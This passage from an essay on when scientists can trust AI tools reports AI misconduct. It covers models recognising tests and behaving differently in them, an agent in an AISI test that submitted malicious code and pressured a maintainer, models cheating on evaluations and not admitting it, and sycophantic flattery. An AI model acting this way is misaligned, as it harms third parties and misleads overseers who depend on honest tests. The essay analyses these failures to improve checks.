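| Expert knowledge | Biologists know which structures are chemically possible | Depends on the user and the request |

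AlphaFold does fairly well on all four, and a general language model does not do fully well on any. The view therefore supports trusting some AI tools much more than others, which seems right.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and explains why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.95, and when they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in believing the original network's classifications even so, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network does not account for. Other critics suspected that it had only learned to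 detect smiles.

Durán therefore wants evidence, besides technical performance, that a model fits with established scientific knowledge and survives debate and replication. Durán also accepts that a model may be reliable in one place and not in another. For example, when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advises on cancer treatment, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

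Durán's view fits the history of aspirin better than Duede's does. Evidence of reliability justified trust in the drug for decades, and evidence of harm later justified withdrawing that trust for children. But Durán does not say how to weigh different kinds of evidence against each other, or how to tell in advance in which cases a model will be reliable. A laboratory that adopted the theory would mostly keep collecting the same evidence as before.

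Both sides deny that a high score is enough, but they disagree about whether scientists also need to know something about the inside of the model. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents the choice as three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third. A reliabilist might more naturally reject the second, because people had good reason to believe predictions based on litmus before there was any chemistry to derive them from.

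### Someone to answer for the result

According to Koskinen, even a reliable tool may lack something that trust between scientists requires. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers think this requires trust in a moral sense. A colleague who invents data betrays the team, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints the climber. On this view, we can properly trust only people who can take responsibility for their actions.

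On this account, we can trust ordinary instruments because somebody can answer for them. People who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers. Koskinen argues that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a deep learning model, because not even its developers know everything that affects its output. Scientists who use the model cannot make up for this by watching it closely. They will notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may miss an equally serious mistake that is less absurd.

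Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies to Koskinen that taking responsibility doesn't require full understanding. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, although they don't know how the child's brain works. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard no one could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions. Scientists deal with the opacity of human minds through outside controls such as training, peer review and replication, and developers and auditors can impose similar controls on AI. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard might excuse companies from responsibility for their products.

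Koskinen had anticipated part of this reply. Scientists ask a colleague to justify a conclusion with an argument that others can examine, which need not describe how the colleague reached it. An opaque classifier may provide no such argument. Peters answers that researchers' explanations are often rationalisations too. That is true, but an argument can be sound even if its author thought of it after reaching the conclusion.

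*Of opaque oracles* offers a better answer. Using AlphaFold 2 as its example, it argues that scientists need evidence that the model is reliable, and need to be able to trust the researchers who gathered that evidence. The tool's testers then answer for it instead of its designers, and the testers' data and methods can be examined.

Biologists can trust AlphaFold without inspecting it because many people have tested it on the task they use it for. When a scientist asks a language model to find the flaw in a new analysis, there may be no such tests to rely on. The scientist then has to take personal responsibility for the result, as the students on Gogovi's course had to, and can do so only after checking it.

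### What interpretability research adds

Duede's argument depends partly on the state of research in 2022. At the time, Duede saw no good reason to believe that neural networks contain general rules that people could understand. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had mostly developed ways to show which parts of an input influence an output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) have since traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two. Duede thought nobody could find this kind of rule, and a researcher who knows it can investigate when it would fail. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, so its own account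 was no guide to the rule it had used.

The result weakens Duede's premise but doesn't refute it. The researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation covers a particular prompt or a family of similar ones. Duede asked for rules that show where a model as a whole can be trusted, and nobody can yet supply them for a task such as reviewing a statistical analysis.

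Interpretability can also be useful when it doesn't reveal how a model reached an answer, because researchers can still read the model's internal signal of whether the answer is right. But software that reads such a signal is itself an instrument fitted to data, so someone has to validate it and monitor it for drift.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust in AI does not require interpretability. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop. On Shen's view, people need to be able to run the model whenever they like and see how it behaves. Explanations can also mislead, so relying on one means trusting the method that produced it. Similarly, Žliobaitė points out that an explanation of one output may be little help in judging whether a measurement is valid for a given scientific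 purpose.

Shen's argument assumes that the model is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input and random numbers. A hospital can run such a model on its own computer, but a scientist who uses a language model over the internet usually does not have a fixed one. However often people run a model, they see its behaviour only on the inputs they try. Looking inside the model would be most valuable for finding behaviour that tests are unlikely to reveal, including behaviour that changes because the model detects a test.

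### Tools that respond to a test

Volkswagen built diesel cars that behaved differently when they were being tested. Their software recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then turned them down in normal driving. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions on ordinary roads and reported that two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception the next year, and about 11 million cars were found to have the software.

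The official tests had correctly measured emissions in the laboratory. Repeating them would only have produced more passes, because the mistake was to infer emissions on the road from those results.

People at Volkswagen designed the software to do this, but a language model could acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Developers train models on huge numbers of graded exercises and on text that describes how people test AI, and a model may learn from these to respond differently to inputs that look like tests. This doesn't require an intent to deceive, just as the ruler-recognising model has no intent to mislead doctors.

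Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models records of conversations and tasks from both. The best model separated the two with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. But a model can recognise a test without identifying what it measures. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out the purpose of a test by the research group Apollo. A wrong guess can still distort the result, because the model adapts its behaviour to the purpose it guessed.

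This can make an improvement hard to interpret, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, during a routine test of AI agents' cyber skills. The agents had open internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

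AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful. A model's statements about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

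Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may have become safer, they may have behaved better because they recognised the test, or both. When a repaired scanner produces a better image of a phantom, nobody has to consider whether it did so because it recognised the test.

The same doubt applies to reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They confirmed no cases, though two of the models often refused to help, which is easy to see and would be a nuisance in real use. The lack of confirmed sabotage is good news, but how good depends on whether the models would behave the same way outside a test.

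### Cheating on tasks

Models can also spoil a test by passing it in a way the testers did not intend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In AISI's tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. All the models tried to cheat at least sometimes.

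The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates based on 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the three GPT models may cheat equally often. The true rates could be higher, because AISI used another language model to detect cheating and it may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that how companies train their models matters more than how capable the models are.

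Asking the models whether they had tried to cheat was unreliable, because they did not always admit it. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. They described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

Undetected cheating inflates a score. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and passes 10 more by cheating, it scores 50%. A scientist's new problem has no hidden answer for the model to find, so the honest rate of 40% is the better guide. The model may also give the scientist work that only looks successful. AISI reads its test records by hand to prevent inflated scores and believes that no cheating has affected its published results, but it warns that reading them takes time and may become harder.

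How often a model cheats compared with other models can depend on the tasks. According to Forkast, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before. In AISI's tests, however, the same model cheated about as often as its predecessors. A scientist choosing a model should therefore look for cheating rates on tasks similar to the planned work.

Even a low rate of cheating matters to someone who uses a model heavily. If a model has an independent 1% chance of cheating on each task, it has an 87% chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. A public test may also understate the rate, because a model that recognises the scenarios might cheat less in them than it does elsewhere.

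### Answers that please the user

Unlike a potassium analyser, a language model often has information about the answer its user hopes for, because the user has told it. Models can favour answers that the user will like, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Results had looked good in the company's pre-release tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

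Sycophancy makes tests less representative of real use if the test questions are neutral and the real ones are not. Suppose a model approves 10% of flawed analyses when the question is neutral, and 30% when the user says how much they hope the result is right. A group that tests with neutral questions but expresses such hopes in real use will see three times as many flawed analyses approved as it expected.

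This problem is easier to fix than test recognition, and the group can work on it without knowing anything about the model's internals. It can submit the same analysis twice, once as its own work and once as a rival's, and compare the verdicts. It can also avoid saying in the request which result it hopes for.

### Which checks still work

Checks on a model's output don't depend on the model's indifference. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whatever led the model to write it, and a cited passage either supports a claim or doesn't. But these checks can fail if an agent can interfere with them, for instance by changing the tests its code has to pass. Some models in AISI's study probed the testing software to see whether it would reveal the solution, so the check has to run where the agent can't reach it.

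Random audits of real work are also a good check. If a group examines a random sample of last month's outputs, the model had no separate test to detect when it produced them. The researchers in West Virginia similarly measured cars on the road. An audit can still miss faults that leave no trace in the output or in the records of the agent's actions.

Tests of conduct are weaker evidence. If an agent follows the rules in 500 staged scenarios, the usual calculation puts its rate of violations below about 0.6%, but only for scenarios like those. If the agent can tell staged scenarios from real work, the figure may not apply to real work.

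The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use, and there is a precise sense in which this helps. A model can respond only to its input. If a test copies a real request exactly, including the files and instructions that came with it, the model has nothing by which to tell them apart. For tests that are not exact copies, imagine the best possible detector sorting a mixture of half tests and half real requests, and getting a share *q* of them right. Then:

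difference in the rate of misconduct between use and tests ≤ 2*q* − 1

Let *q* be the share of tasks that the best possible detector would sort correctly, given an equal mixture of test and real tasks. If a model misbehaved much more often in real use than in tests, anyone could sort the mixture by looking for misbehaviour and do better than that detector, which is impossible. With *q* = 51%, the two rates of misbehaviour can differ by at most 2 percentage points. With *q* = 60%, a model that never misbehaves in tests could still do so in up to 20% of real tasks.

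Tests drawn from real use can greatly narrow the gap between testing and real use, but it is hard to show that they have closed it. Nobody knows how well the best possible detector could distinguish the tests from real work, so a later model might do it even if today's models can't. Long tasks are also hard to copy, because once the agent does something the original agent did not, the testers have to invent what happens next. The situations that matter most, such as a chance to do serious damage unobserved, are rare in the records of ordinary work.

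A research group that only wants to know how well a model summarises papers can avoid most of these difficulties by testing it on the group's past requests, in their original wording, and checking the summaries against the papers. But if an agent has access to the group's files, instruments or accounts, checking its work afterwards won't recover a sample it has used up or data it has sent to a stranger. The group has to rely on predicting how the agent will behave or restrict what it can reach.
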